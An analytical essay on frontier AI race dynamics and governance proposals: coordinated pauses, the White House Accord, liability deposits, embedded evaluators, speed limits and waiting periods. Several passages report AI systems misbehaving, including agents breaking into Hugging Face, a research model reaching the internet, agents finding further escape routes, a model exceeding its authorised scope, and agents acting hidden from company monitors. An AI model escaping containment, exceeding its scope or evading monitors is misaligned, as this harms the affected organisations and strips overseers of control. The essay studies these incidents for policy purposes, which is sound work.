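On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Amodei said no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. Anthropic had raised its own standards and wanted time to protect its model weights from theft and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably its models behave as intended.

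Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds that the company had postponed the general release of some advanced models that fell short of its standards and limited internal use of another while testing continued. The company would also try a waiting period before using new models to help build their successors.

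Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied by January. He called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If the gap were three months, a complete six-week stop would use up half of it. Anthropic's stop was partial, because smaller research projects continued and it had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

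Anthropic disclosed the delay on the last day of November, so rivals had no chance to respond to it that month. OpenAI proposed shared limits hours after the disclosure.

Anthropic also appears to have been ahead when it made the announcement. In mid-November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines results from several tests, compared with 62 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 61 for Neon, according to Jagran Josh. Under the policy as narrowed in February, one would expect a pause to come from a company in the lead, though Anthropic may not consider a small lead on one index significant.

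### The episodes compared

| Episode | Trigger | What stopped | How long | What rivals did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Policy revision | Nothing | Not applicable | Anthropic had a similar clause |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Policy revision | Nothing | Not applicable | OpenAI kept its halt clause |
| OpenAI, after the July break-in | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks | Anthropic paused some training |
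| OpenAI, August 2026 | Astra might be Critical | Astra work below the new security standard, largest run | Largest run restarted on 28 August | Anthropic paused some training |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Research model reached the internet | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | 11 days | Anthropic and Google launched models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Model exceeded its authorised scope in tests | Planned October release | GPT-6.2 out by November | Google launched three models in November |
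| Anthropic, November 2026 | Higher internal standards | Next pretraining run | At least six weeks | OpenAI proposed shared limits |

The policy revisions fit the model's prediction well. In each, a company changed its rule before the rule forced it to stop, and the change made a future stop less likely if a rival was careless or close behind. OpenAI's planned revision of August 2026 is harder to classify. The company said it needed a broader approach and stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, so the new version could be stricter than the old one.

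The stops fit the model poorly, since a firm that cared only about its position wouldn't have made them. But the August hold on Astra is the only clear case on record of a developer slowing down because a model might have crossed a capability threshold the developer had published. A security incident prompted the September pause, poor behaviour in tests kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, and Anthropic delayed its run to meet standards it had just raised.

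The stops were also short. In the two-firm model's example of a lone halt, a company gets 6 if it stops, when it could get 10 by continuing. If that loss of 4 comes from a one-year stop and grows evenly with time, the loss would be about 0.12 for 11 days, 0.23 for three weeks and 0.46 for six weeks. A company might accept losses of that size for a modest gain in trust, or to avoid a small chance of a very expensive accident, but it doesn't follow that it would stop for a year.

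It is unclear whether the companies paused for long enough. OpenAI had a new containment failure less than a month after restarting its largest run, and the agents it then ran against its own systems found more ways to escape. The August repairs were therefore incomplete. The model would predict this if competition pushed OpenAI to restart early, but honest engineers with no rivals could have missed the same flaws.

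### Other reasons to stop

Security incidents alone explain much of the record. A company whose agents have broken into somebody else's computers has an obvious reason to stop and repair the fault. By late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But incidents can't fully explain the decision of 7 August, because Astra had no part in the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in may well have made OpenAI quicker to act, though. Amodei's statement, if true, rules out security incidents as the reason for Anthropic's delay.

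Reputation could explain more. When OpenAI declared Astra Critical, it told the public both that it was being careful and that it had an exceptionally powerful model. A company may also slow down on its own in the hope of avoiding a government order. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had voluntarily informed the administration of its plan to delay Astra. Less than two months earlier, the government had ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two models.

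OpenAI would presumably reply that it made real sacrifices. It warned customers that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, and such a warning makes a model harder to sell. OpenAI says the summer pause carried out its commitment to slow or stop work on systems it couldn't sufficiently safeguard, though some research continued.

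A public offering of shares might also affect these decisions. The Business Times reported on OpenAI's revenue in August 2026 in the context of a coming offering. Investors would punish a catastrophe, but they would also dislike an unreleased product or a lost lead, so an offering could push a company toward caution or toward release. The companies don't mention an offering when they explain their decisions, and without evidence from inside the companies there is little reason to give this factor much weight.

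Critics could also suspect that a leading company wants to slow its rivals. In its policy newsletter, OpenAI called for changes to California's SB 53 that would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. OpenAI had just built such monitoring at considerable expense, and a legal duty would impose similar costs on its rivals. Amodei's proposed legislation would let regulators block training as well as releases. The same OpenAI newsletter reported that the company had joined a data-centre development of about 8 gigawatts in Ohio, so it was still planning to expand.

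In its statement of 30 November, OpenAI said that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost", and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other developers worked to comparable standards. It wants shared rules so that caution doesn't put a company at a disadvantage. Under the two-firm model, a sincere company would make that request, but a leader that wanted to protect its position would ask for much the same thing.

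The order of events is weak evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic are sincere. Both slowed some of their own work before any rule bound their rivals, which would have put them at a disadvantage if their aim was to hold back competitors. Supporting a rule that burdened them more than companies further behind would be stronger evidence.

### No common line to reach

None of these episodes could show developers rushing to reach a common binding threshold, because there wasn't one. When Astra reached OpenAI's threshold, Anthropic and Google were free to continue, so OpenAI did not lock in a lead by reaching it first, and its rivals had no reason to hurry towards the same threshold. The companies' thresholds also differed, and each company decided for itself when a model had crossed its threshold.

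Google's November releases are also not good evidence of a rush to market ahead of the Sanders and Casar bill, because Google was already trying to make up for its long delay.

OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one evening in August and told its rivals, along with everyone else, the next day. If a common halt at the Critical level had been in force, Anthropic and Google would have had to stop as well, and both would have wanted to know in July how close Astra was to that level.

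## Rules that reduce the reward for arriving first

In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed a common halt of that kind and described how one developer's failed test could stop all the others. Their scheme protects a company that tests honestly from losing ground to its rivals. It does less to reduce the leader's reward, which in the two-firm model is the gap between W and L, the payoffs for arriving first and second. Other rules narrow that gap more directly, though each has drawbacks.

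### One failed test stops everyone

The scheme has five steps:

1. Testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back its release, restricts access to similar models already in use, and stops publishing related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
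4. During the pause, the developer isolates the failed model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest could be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

One reason to stop rivals as well is that models of similar size and design are likely to develop similar abilities, so a capability that appears at one company may soon appear at the others. If only the first company stopped, its rivals would keep scaling up models that pose the same danger.

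Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ mainly in who has authority over the developers.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who decides on the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The other developers, through contract penalties | Developers together |
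| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | A regulator |

They want a legal requirement eventually, but think the mutual auditor comes closest to being both worthwhile and achievable. A developer could still breach either kind of contract and pay damages, so they suggest tying the penalty to revenue to make a breach prohibitively expensive.

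In the earlier example, company A is at 100 and company B is at 90. If A failed a test and halted alone, B could overtake it. Under coordinated pausing, A stays ten points ahead and loses only the income from its delayed model. This is the scheme's main advantage, and it matters a good deal when companies run their own tests.

A common halt freezes the leader's lead, which gives developers a reason to race for first place before it begins. Alaga and Schuett recognise part of this problem. They warn that a leader might dishonestly trigger a pause to hold back its rivals, and that where developers use different auditors, a company that has fallen behind might trigger one to catch up. Open testing and whistleblower protection would make either abuse riskier.

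How much of its lead A keeps depends on which models count as "similar" to A's, a term Alaga and Schuett leave undefined. B has to stop at 90 if every frontier model counts, but may continue to 95 if only models within five points do. If the gap between W and L shrinks in proportion to the lead, and W is 10, halving the lead would raise L from 6 to 8 and lower the break-even chance of disaster from 13 per cent to 6, the same as in the open race. A narrow definition therefore makes the rule more like an individual cap and weakens the rush, but it also lets more developers come close to the dangerous level.

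False alarms are another drawback, because each one stops the whole industry. If five developers each tested two safe models a year, and each test had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly failing the model, there would be a 40 per cent chance of at least one needless halt in any given year. Alaga and Schuett want the danger threshold to be very high for this reason, though they admit that a dangerous model could then pass.

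### The antitrust problem

Competitors who agree to stop developing a product can look like a cartel. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, and Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits unreasonable restraints of trade. Alaga and Schuett, who say they aren't antitrust specialists, note that US courts may reject the defence that an anticompetitive agreement serves the public.

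They suggest several ways to lower the legal risk. Developers could each promise to pause without discussing it with one another. An auditor could pass on news of a failed test, so that the companies never exchange it directly. The scheme should also avoid any limit on prices or output that would help developers profit, and any retaliation against a company that stays out.

Separate promises may be safer in court, but they build less trust. In the stag-hunt games, each side stops only if it is confident that the other will, and companies that aren't allowed to discuss their plans have less reason to be confident. A legal duty would avoid this problem because the companies wouldn't need to agree with each other. A mutual auditor is a middle option, since each company signs its own contract but knows that its rivals have signed with the same auditor.

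American antitrust law may leave some room for cooperation. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, cites Department of Justice guidance under which qualifying joint ventures and standards bodies get a "rule of reason" review, where courts weigh an arrangement's benefits against its harm to competition instead of condemning it automatically. Gan thinks the paper's model supports treating safety standards and limits on research speed differently from agreements on prices, but doesn't claim that an antitrust exemption would be harmless.

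### Who may restart first

A company can lose the lead that a halt preserves if its rivals restart first. Alaga and Schuett expect that if each developer decides for itself when to resume, rivals will want to do so before the company whose model failed. At five points a month, B would catch up with A if it resumed two months earlier, and would be ten points ahead if it resumed four months earlier. A company that foresaw this would have the same reason to avoid failing a test as if it had to halt alone.

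A regulator could use the restart order to reward caution. Suppose the company with the best safety evidence may resume first, and that resuming first instead of second is worth R. Two careful firms would each have an even chance of getting R, while a firm that hurried would lose it to a careful rival. Under the common halt, a careful firm with a careful rival expects 8 + R/2. A firm that hurried alone would expect 9.2, even if its haste added no danger. Once R is more than 2.4, hurrying is therefore worse for the firm than being careful at any level of risk. If a ten-point lead is worth 4, then 2.4 is the value of a six-point lead, or a head start of about five weeks at five points a month.

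This assumes the regulator can always tell which firm was careful. If it picks the right firm only three times out of four, R has to be twice as large, which means a head start of about ten weeks. If its choice is no better than chance, no head start is large enough. The rule also fails if a firm can produce impressive evidence by spending more on it, or by planting only crude misbehaviour for its monitors to catch.

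Even the best evidence might be poor, so a sensible rule would first require every company to meet a fixed standard and use the ranking only to decide the order. Reviewing all the evidence on one announced date would also help, because a company would then gain nothing by submitting early.

The head start would also be hard to set. If companies had stockpiled compute during the halt, five weeks might be worth far more than six points. A trailing company might find it easier to show that its weaker model was safe, so the rule could often let it catch up with the leader. The two would then start the next stretch of development evenly matched, which is the most dangerous position in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

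### Halting before the prize grows

Some people who favour a halt would wait until AI reaches human level, meaning it can do most jobs as well as skilled people. They think AI isn't catastrophically dangerous before then and that human-level systems would help with safety research. In *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, the blogger MichaelDickens (2026) argues that halting at that point would be harder than halting as soon as possible.

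The main reason is that human-level AI would be enormously valuable, so companies and their lobbyists would fight much harder against stopping. If W and L both grew tenfold, firms in the two-firm model wouldn't hurry any more, but they would be more tempted to ignore a halt. A firm that lost 4 by stopping alone would lose 40, while a fixed fine or the damage to its reputation for ignoring the halt might not have grown.

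MichaelDickens adds that a model able to speed up safety research could also speed up capabilities research, probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. Secret research would also be harder to detect if one person with the latest model could do work that used to need a team of PhDs. He doubts the plan for a careful company to build a lead and then use it for safety work at the last moment. The company would have to choose between certainly losing profit and possibly causing a catastrophe, and he expects that pressure to distort its judgement of the risk.

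He also says waiting might help because the public already dislikes AI, and if AI starts taking people's jobs, voters may demand a halt strongly enough to outweigh the economic pressure. He concedes that by the time governments agree on a policy, halting "as soon as possible" may already mean halting at human level.

The argument is based on how hard each halt would be to start and police, but an early halt might also have to last longer. In an invented example, an early halt has a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year and must last ten years, while a late one has a 20 per cent chance each year and must last two. The early halt then has a 60 per cent chance of lasting long enough, and the late one 64 per cent. If human-level AI didn't shorten the safety work much, the late halt would have to last longer, and the early one would have the better chance. The case for waiting therefore depends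 heavily on how much human-level AI would shorten that work.

### How much of the race comes from the prize

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, estimates how much of a race's speed comes from the prize for winning. In Gan's model, three equal labs each choose a fixed share of their computing power for capabilities research. The labs pass through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate before each level of capability is reached.

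Two forces make the three labs go faster than they would want to as a group. First, a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win the commercial prize. Second, each lab ignores most of the hazard its speed creates. When one lab slows down, all three become safer, but it counts only its own third of the benefit.

Gan expresses each lab's choice as a hurdle, which is the reduction in hazard that would persuade it to accept one more month of delay. With the model's numbers, arriving a month earlier is worth 0.25 per cent to a lab because it values early profits more than later ones. It is worth another 2.5 per cent because it improves the lab's odds of winning the prize. As the lab counts only a third of the benefit of slowing down, its hurdle is three times the total, or about 8.3 per cent a month. For N labs,

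hurdle = N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how strongly a head start affects the odds, and π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. The values are N = 3, r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5. With this κ, a lab that is a year ahead of two level rivals wins the prize 55 per cent of the time.

A common rule sets the same research share for every lab to maximise their combined payoff. Because some lab always wins the prize, the contest no longer rewards speed, and the rule takes the whole hazard into account. Its hurdle is only 0.25 per cent. The table shows the result of each combination of forces. The 37 months in the third row come from applying the paper's formula to its research share.

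| Case | Hurdle per month | Share of compute for research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race with both forces | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Contest half as decisive | 4.5% | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Contest only, with each lab counting all its own hazard | 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Ignored hazard only, with no contest | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
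| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest from the race lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is about 91 per cent of the improvement that the common rule achieves. If each lab first has to count all the hazard it creates, the chance drops to 33 per cent, and removing the contest then accounts for only 39 per cent of the improvement. The two forces multiply each other, so whichever one the calculation removes first accounts for most of the improvement. Gan reports the contest's average share across the two orders, 65 per cent.

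The second row may be more useful to a regulator than any of these percentages. Making the contest half as decisive, for instance by helping customers switch to a later model, lengthens the takeoff period by 11 months and cuts the chance of catastrophe by about a third. A rule can therefore help considerably even if it only narrows the gap in reward between first and second place.

### What the numbers rest on

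The inputs are judgements about a scenario, not measurements. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then assumed that racing labs put half their compute into research, and chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. Gan acknowledges that the contest's large role in the hurdle therefore comes mostly from these assumptions. The model shows only that if labs race that fast despite that much danger, impatience and ignored hazard can't be the whole explanation.

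The contest matters less when the danger is lower. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, removing the contest closes 69 per cent of the gap when it is removed first and 20 per cent when it is removed second, an average of 44 per cent. Below about 12 per cent, impatience and disregard for the hazard would push labs past the assumed speed even without a contest. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10 per cent, though those aren't estimates for a race at full speed.

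The common rule also serves the labs rather than the public, because it leaves out what customers gain from better models and what everyone else would lose in a catastrophe. It is extreme, too. With a research share of 0.06 per cent, labs almost stop capabilities research at first and rely on computing power that doubles every six months. If the rule could delay the end of takeoff by at most a year, the best research share would be 7.7 per cent and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

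### Publishing everything, or slowing down alone

In Gan's model, both forces would also disappear if every lab published its capability findings immediately. All the labs would work from the same frontier, so none could get ahead and there would be no contest. Each lab's research would also advance all the labs together, so its effects on the shared danger and the shared arrival date would stay in proportion, and the lab would give them the same relative weight as under the common rule. Total research would fall to the same 0.06 per cent.

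Real publication would fall well short of this. A lab that published its findings after six months would keep a six-month lead, and it could withhold some research entirely. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would read the findings too. Coordinated pausing instead requires developers to stop publishing related research, so that nobody else can reproduce a dangerous capability. Immediate publication might suit a race in which haste is the main danger, but it would be reckless if the spread of the capability were more dangerous.

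One lab's restraint does much less than a common rule. If one of the three labs cut its research to 0.06 per cent, the other two would slow only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 per cent. That reduction is 27 per cent of what the same limit would achieve if it applied to all three. Rivals could even respond to a little restraint by speeding up if the prize were smaller relative to the labs' other value. This result is less hopeful than the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which rivals slow down after a credible commitment.

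### The White House Accord

The leading American developers have signed a joint safety commitment, but it does not address the race between them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

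Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes long extracts that set out four layers of safeguards. Each company must monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure the models don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it again. A committee of independent directors receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories accept that it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

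Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards, but the accord doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The accord also contains no penalties, no limit on speed and no duty to publish what the auditors find.

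In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each lab gains as much from speed as before. Audits might still lead labs to do more safety work. If every lab raised safety work from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 54 per cent. But research would also rise from 50 to 75 per cent of compute, because safer development makes speed less risky. Under a common rule with the same safety effort, the chance of catastrophe would be 4 per cent.

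The model doesn't include auditors, so it provides no evidence about whether the audits would be any good. Real audits might slow a company by finding faults that it has to repair, as OpenAI's own tests did in September. But the accord doesn't let the auditor delay a training run, and a company that wants to keep its place has a strong reason to make the repairs while training continues.

### Charging the winner for the danger

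Liability discourages racing by making a hasty victory more expensive. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar David Tan, describes a race in which a shared catastrophe deters nobody because it enters every player's payoff equally and so cancels out. A charge that falls only on whoever deploys first would not cancel out.

Suppose deployment costs 10, the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and each of two players would lose 100 in a disaster. The first to deploy gets the whole prize, worth V, if the system is safe. A player that deploys expects 0.8V − 20 − 10, and a player that waits while its rival deploys expects −20. Both payoffs include the expected disaster loss of 20, so deploying first is better than waiting once V exceeds 12.5. A player with no rival would wait until V exceeded 37.5. Deployment benefits the two players jointly only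 if V exceeds 62.5, because a disaster would hurt both.

If the player that deploys must also pay a liability of 50 when the system proves unsafe, the threshold for going first rises from 12.5 to 25. Raising it to 62.5 requires a liability of 200, twice what the disaster would cost one player. Tan calls this the double liability rule and concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller liability still helps, and Tan expects the rule to work best for disasters that are severe but survivable.

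No court could collect after a catastrophe that killed everyone, so the developer would have to hand over the money beforehand, to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. It would lose the money if it deployed a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not any harm followed. In the paper's equations, however, the developer loses the money only if the system is in fact misaligned. The amount of money required differs enormously between these two triggers.

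In the two-firm model with a common halt, hurrying alone raises a firm's expected payoff from 8 to 9.2, before counting any danger. If the firm loses its deposit only in a disaster, the deposit needed to deter hurrying grows as disaster becomes less likely.

| Chance of disaster from haste | Deposit needed if lost only in a disaster | Deposit needed if lost for skipping certification |
|---|---|---|
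| 6.3% | 10 | 0.6 |
| 3% | 31 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 111 | 1.1 |

At a 1 per cent chance of disaster, the first kind of deposit is eleven times the value of winning. The second kind is never more than 1.2 times that value, provided that the certifier can always tell when a firm has cut corners. If the certifier notices only half the time, the deposit has to double, which is still affordable. A deposit is therefore a practical tool against skipped precautions, but its effectiveness depends on the quality of the inspection. It also doesn't stop a firm from hurrying in ways the certificate doesn't cover.

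A developer might still willingly forfeit its deposit if winning would bring total dominance, so Tan would combine liability with a windfall clause, under which the winner shares its gains with the others. In the same example, guaranteeing the loser 40 per cent of the prize raises the threshold for deployment to 62.5, even without liability. With an equal split, neither player would ever want to deploy first, because it would bear the cost of deployment and gain no more than its rival. Tan considers some excess delay acceptable when the alternative is ruin, though the delay would also hold back a safe system.

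In the two-firm model, a transfer of 1 from winner to loser changes the common halt's payoffs from 10 and 6 to 9 and 7, and lowers the break-even chance from 13 to 7 per cent. A transfer of 2 removes the reason to hurry. But a company that is sure of a share has less reason to invest, and competition authorities would probably find profit-sharing between rivals harder to accept than a safety pause. The clause matters most when the winner has overwhelming power, yet such a winner might refuse to pay.

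### Making a rival's stop visible

A deposit and a halt both depend on somebody knowing what goes on inside a company. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests embedded evaluators to help rivals discover a breach sooner. These are outsiders who work at the company continuously, with access to its computers, records and staff. If company B secretly kept training during a halt and gained five points a month, it would gain 30 points if a rival took six months to notice, but only about one if an evaluator reported it within a week.

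The accord's outside auditor could take on this role but hasn't yet. An auditor that reports to a company's own board gives rivals no assurance that the company has stopped. To provide that assurance, the auditor would need permission to tell the other companies, or a body they all trusted. Alaga and Schuett would write this permission into each developer's contract with the mutual auditor. That would be a large change from 2025, when none of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed promised not to suppress evaluators' reports.

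What the evaluator reports matters as much as how quickly it reports. Tan expects reliable monitoring to calm the early part of a race, because a leader that knows its rival is years away can take its time. Near the end, Tan expects the opposite effect, because a company that learns its rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system first rather than lose everything. Armstrong and colleagues' model gives a similar result, with teams taking the fewest risks when they don't know how far along any team is.

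An evaluator could avoid much of this by reporting whether a company has stopped while keeping its test scores confidential. Rivals need to know whether the company has stopped to maintain a joint halt, and this information would help them little in a race. But the evaluator would still know the scores, so it would be a target for spies and for competitors seeking to hire its staff. Alaga and Schuett worry that auditors are unlikely to protect a developer's secrets as well as the developer could.

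Evaluators can also be wrong or misled. They can't watch a data centre they don't know about, and a company that pays its evaluators, or can dismiss them, may hear fewer objections. An evaluator who relied on a company's own monitors would also miss whatever the monitors missed, and could report in good faith that everything had stopped when it hadn't. METR and Redwood Research found that agents at OpenAI could take actions hidden from the company's monitors.

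## Speed limits, waiting periods and risk ceilings

Every halting threshold so far has a level that one company can reach before the others. A speed limit restricts how fast capability may advance and sets no final level to race toward, but a company can still hurry to beat its starting date or the series of steps it often includes.

### One large line or many small ones

A limit that tightens slowly gives companies less reason to rush before it takes effect. Suppose companies gain five points a month, and a new law limits them to two from 1 January. A company with five points of work left on that date needs two and a half months to finish instead of one, a delay of six weeks. If the law instead lowers the limit by a quarter of a point each month, the same work takes only a day or two longer. The gradual limit also reaches two points a month, but a year later.

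The argument is weaker for a rule that moves in steps. In the two-firm model's common halt, a ten-point lead is worth 4 units, and a firm hurries if hurrying adds less than 13 per cent to the chance of disaster. If five two-point steps replace the single line, and the lead from winning a step is worth 0.8 units, that limit falls to 2.4 per cent, because the reward is a fifth as large but a disaster would still destroy everything.

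Whether this prevents a rush depends on how dangerous it is to hurry a small step. If hurrying still adds a 10 per cent chance of disaster, neither firm hurries. Skipping a security review might carry this kind of fixed risk, since thieves can steal a badly guarded model however small its advance over the last one. But if the danger shrinks with the step, to 2 per cent, both firms hurry every time. Over five steps, the chance of disaster is then 18 per cent, close to the 19 per cent from one rush to a single line.

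Speed limits also differ in whether they preserve a company's lead between steps. A *shared ceiling* sets the highest level anyone may reach by each date, say 100 in January and 102 in February. A company that reaches 100 early has to wait there while its rivals catch up, as under an individual cap. A *rate limit* lets each company gain two points a month from its current level. If company A has 100 points and company B has 90 when the limit begins, A is still ten points ahead a year later, and B would need five months instead of two to gain ten points. A rate limit therefore preserves leads almost as well as a common halt, and companies would have a strong reason to rush before it began.

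### Four ways to slow the frontier

In late July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter on "pacing" the automated development of AI, or deliberately moderating its speed. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to do this. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* was published on 5 August and describes four options that the government could impose domestically.

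The first is a temporary pause on improving frontier models, including those that a company uses only internally. The government could require companies to spend all their computing power on serving customers. The AI Futures Project sees this as a stopgap until there are rules that allow training to resume. It thinks the main weaknesses are that companies could stockpile training data for later and that people could still find ways to run existing models more efficiently.

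The second option sets minimum shares of compute for outside customers and safety research. In the example, these are 70 and 25 per cent, which leaves 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, so companies would have to publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used the safety share to improve capabilities would be giving its competitors research it had paid for. The safety share would start at perhaps 5 per cent and rise once the publication rules worked.

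Under the third option, only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. The lag would matter most when progress was fast. At five points a month, a nine-month-old model is 45 points behind the newest one, but at one point a month it is nine behind. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could therefore accept the rule without giving up much. The AI Futures Project recommends choosing either this lag or the compute shares, but not both.

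The fourth option is a risk ceiling. Several independent assessors, with the same access as employees, would estimate the chance that a company causes an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI. A weighted average of their estimates would have to stay below a limit, for example 1 per cent a month. The AI Futures Project thinks this would be the best rule if the government could run it well, and thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, also likes it most. The rule would reward safety directly, because a company could stay under the ceiling by using a safer design or withdrawing a misbehaving model instead of slowing down.

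One per cent a month is still a very high risk. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 42 per cent, and after 30 months it would be 60 per cent. A monthly ceiling permits more total risk the longer development takes. The AI Futures Project calls the monthly figure enormously high and contrasts it with the US aviation regulator's limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

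Members of the AI Futures Project are confident that strict limits should begin at about the point where AI fully automates software engineering, a milestone they call the Automated Coder. Their median estimates for it range from 2027 to 2030. But this milestone would also be a threshold, and a company that expected a rate limit there would want to be as far ahead as possible when the limit took effect. The pilot schemes that the project recommends now, such as a minimum of 5 to 20 per cent for safety research, would make the start of strict limits less abrupt.

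### Waiting before a model helps to build the next

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlines legislation, Amodei (2026) argues that the probability of an AI disaster depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it, rather than being fixed. He proposes a legal waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a much more capable model to help develop its successors. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, a qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.

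Anthropic has adopted a shorter version "as an experiment". *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes the commitment. For the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.

The 60-day and 14-day waiting periods would probably both have a small effect. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI might accelerate its own development. In the model, the 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Both delays are shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had argued in September could greatly reduce the danger.

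The delay is short because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. If a new model would make research one and a half times as fast, a company still does work during a 60-day wait that would have taken 40 days with the new model, so it loses only 20 days per generation. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models would follow once self-improvement took off. Even if all research stopped during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 84 days.

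A fixed wait takes up more of each cycle as development speeds up. Under a 60-day wait, a company that trains a better model every six months would use the older one for a third of the time. If AI cut the cycle to 30 days, the company's research would always rely on a model two generations behind its newest. The policy writer Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi quotes, points out that human delays used to create buffers between releases, in which people could study each new model and adapt. He wants companies to create buffers deliberately before automation removes the natural ones.

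If a waiting period applied only to a "much more capable" model, a company could avoid it by making many small improvements that never qualified individually. If every new model triggered the waiting period, companies would have a reason to train fewer models with larger jumps in capability between them, which would give testers less warning.

Outsiders also can't check the 14-day commitment, as techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. Anthropic decides for itself what counts as safety work. The post also reports that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October mentioned a delay of more than a month to a pretraining run, so rivals may have known about the postponement before Amodei announced it on 30 November.

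### What happens to a one-month lead

The next table follows company A when it is one month, or five points, ahead of company B. We assume the compute shares cut both companies' speed from five points a month to two.

| Rule | A's position |
|---|---|
| Pause for everyone | Five points ahead until the restart |
| Minimum compute shares | Five points ahead, which B now needs 2.5 months to cover |
| Nine-month lag on research models | About a month ahead, but A's newest model can't speed up its research for nine months |
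| Risk ceiling | Loses ground if its stronger model reaches the ceiling first, unless A is also safer |
| 60-day wait for both | Can still use its new model for research a month before B |
| 14-day wait for A alone | Research advantage shrinks from 30 days to 16 |
| 60-day wait for A alone | B can use its new model for research a month before A |

A waiting period that applies equally to companies A and B doesn't change the research advantage of finishing first. If A finishes training on 1 January 2027 and B on 1 February, a 60-day wait lets A use its model from 2 March and B from 2 April. A still has a month of faster research to itself. If the model makes research one and a half times as fast, A gains about 15 extra days of progress, as it would without the wait.

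The law could remove this advantage by applying the wait to a level of capability instead of to each company's own model. If nobody could use any model of that level for research before 2 March, A and B would both start on that day. This would turn the waiting period into a shared ceiling that rises on known dates, but it would require a capability measure that works across companies. A could still sell its model a month before B, since the proposed wait restricts only research.

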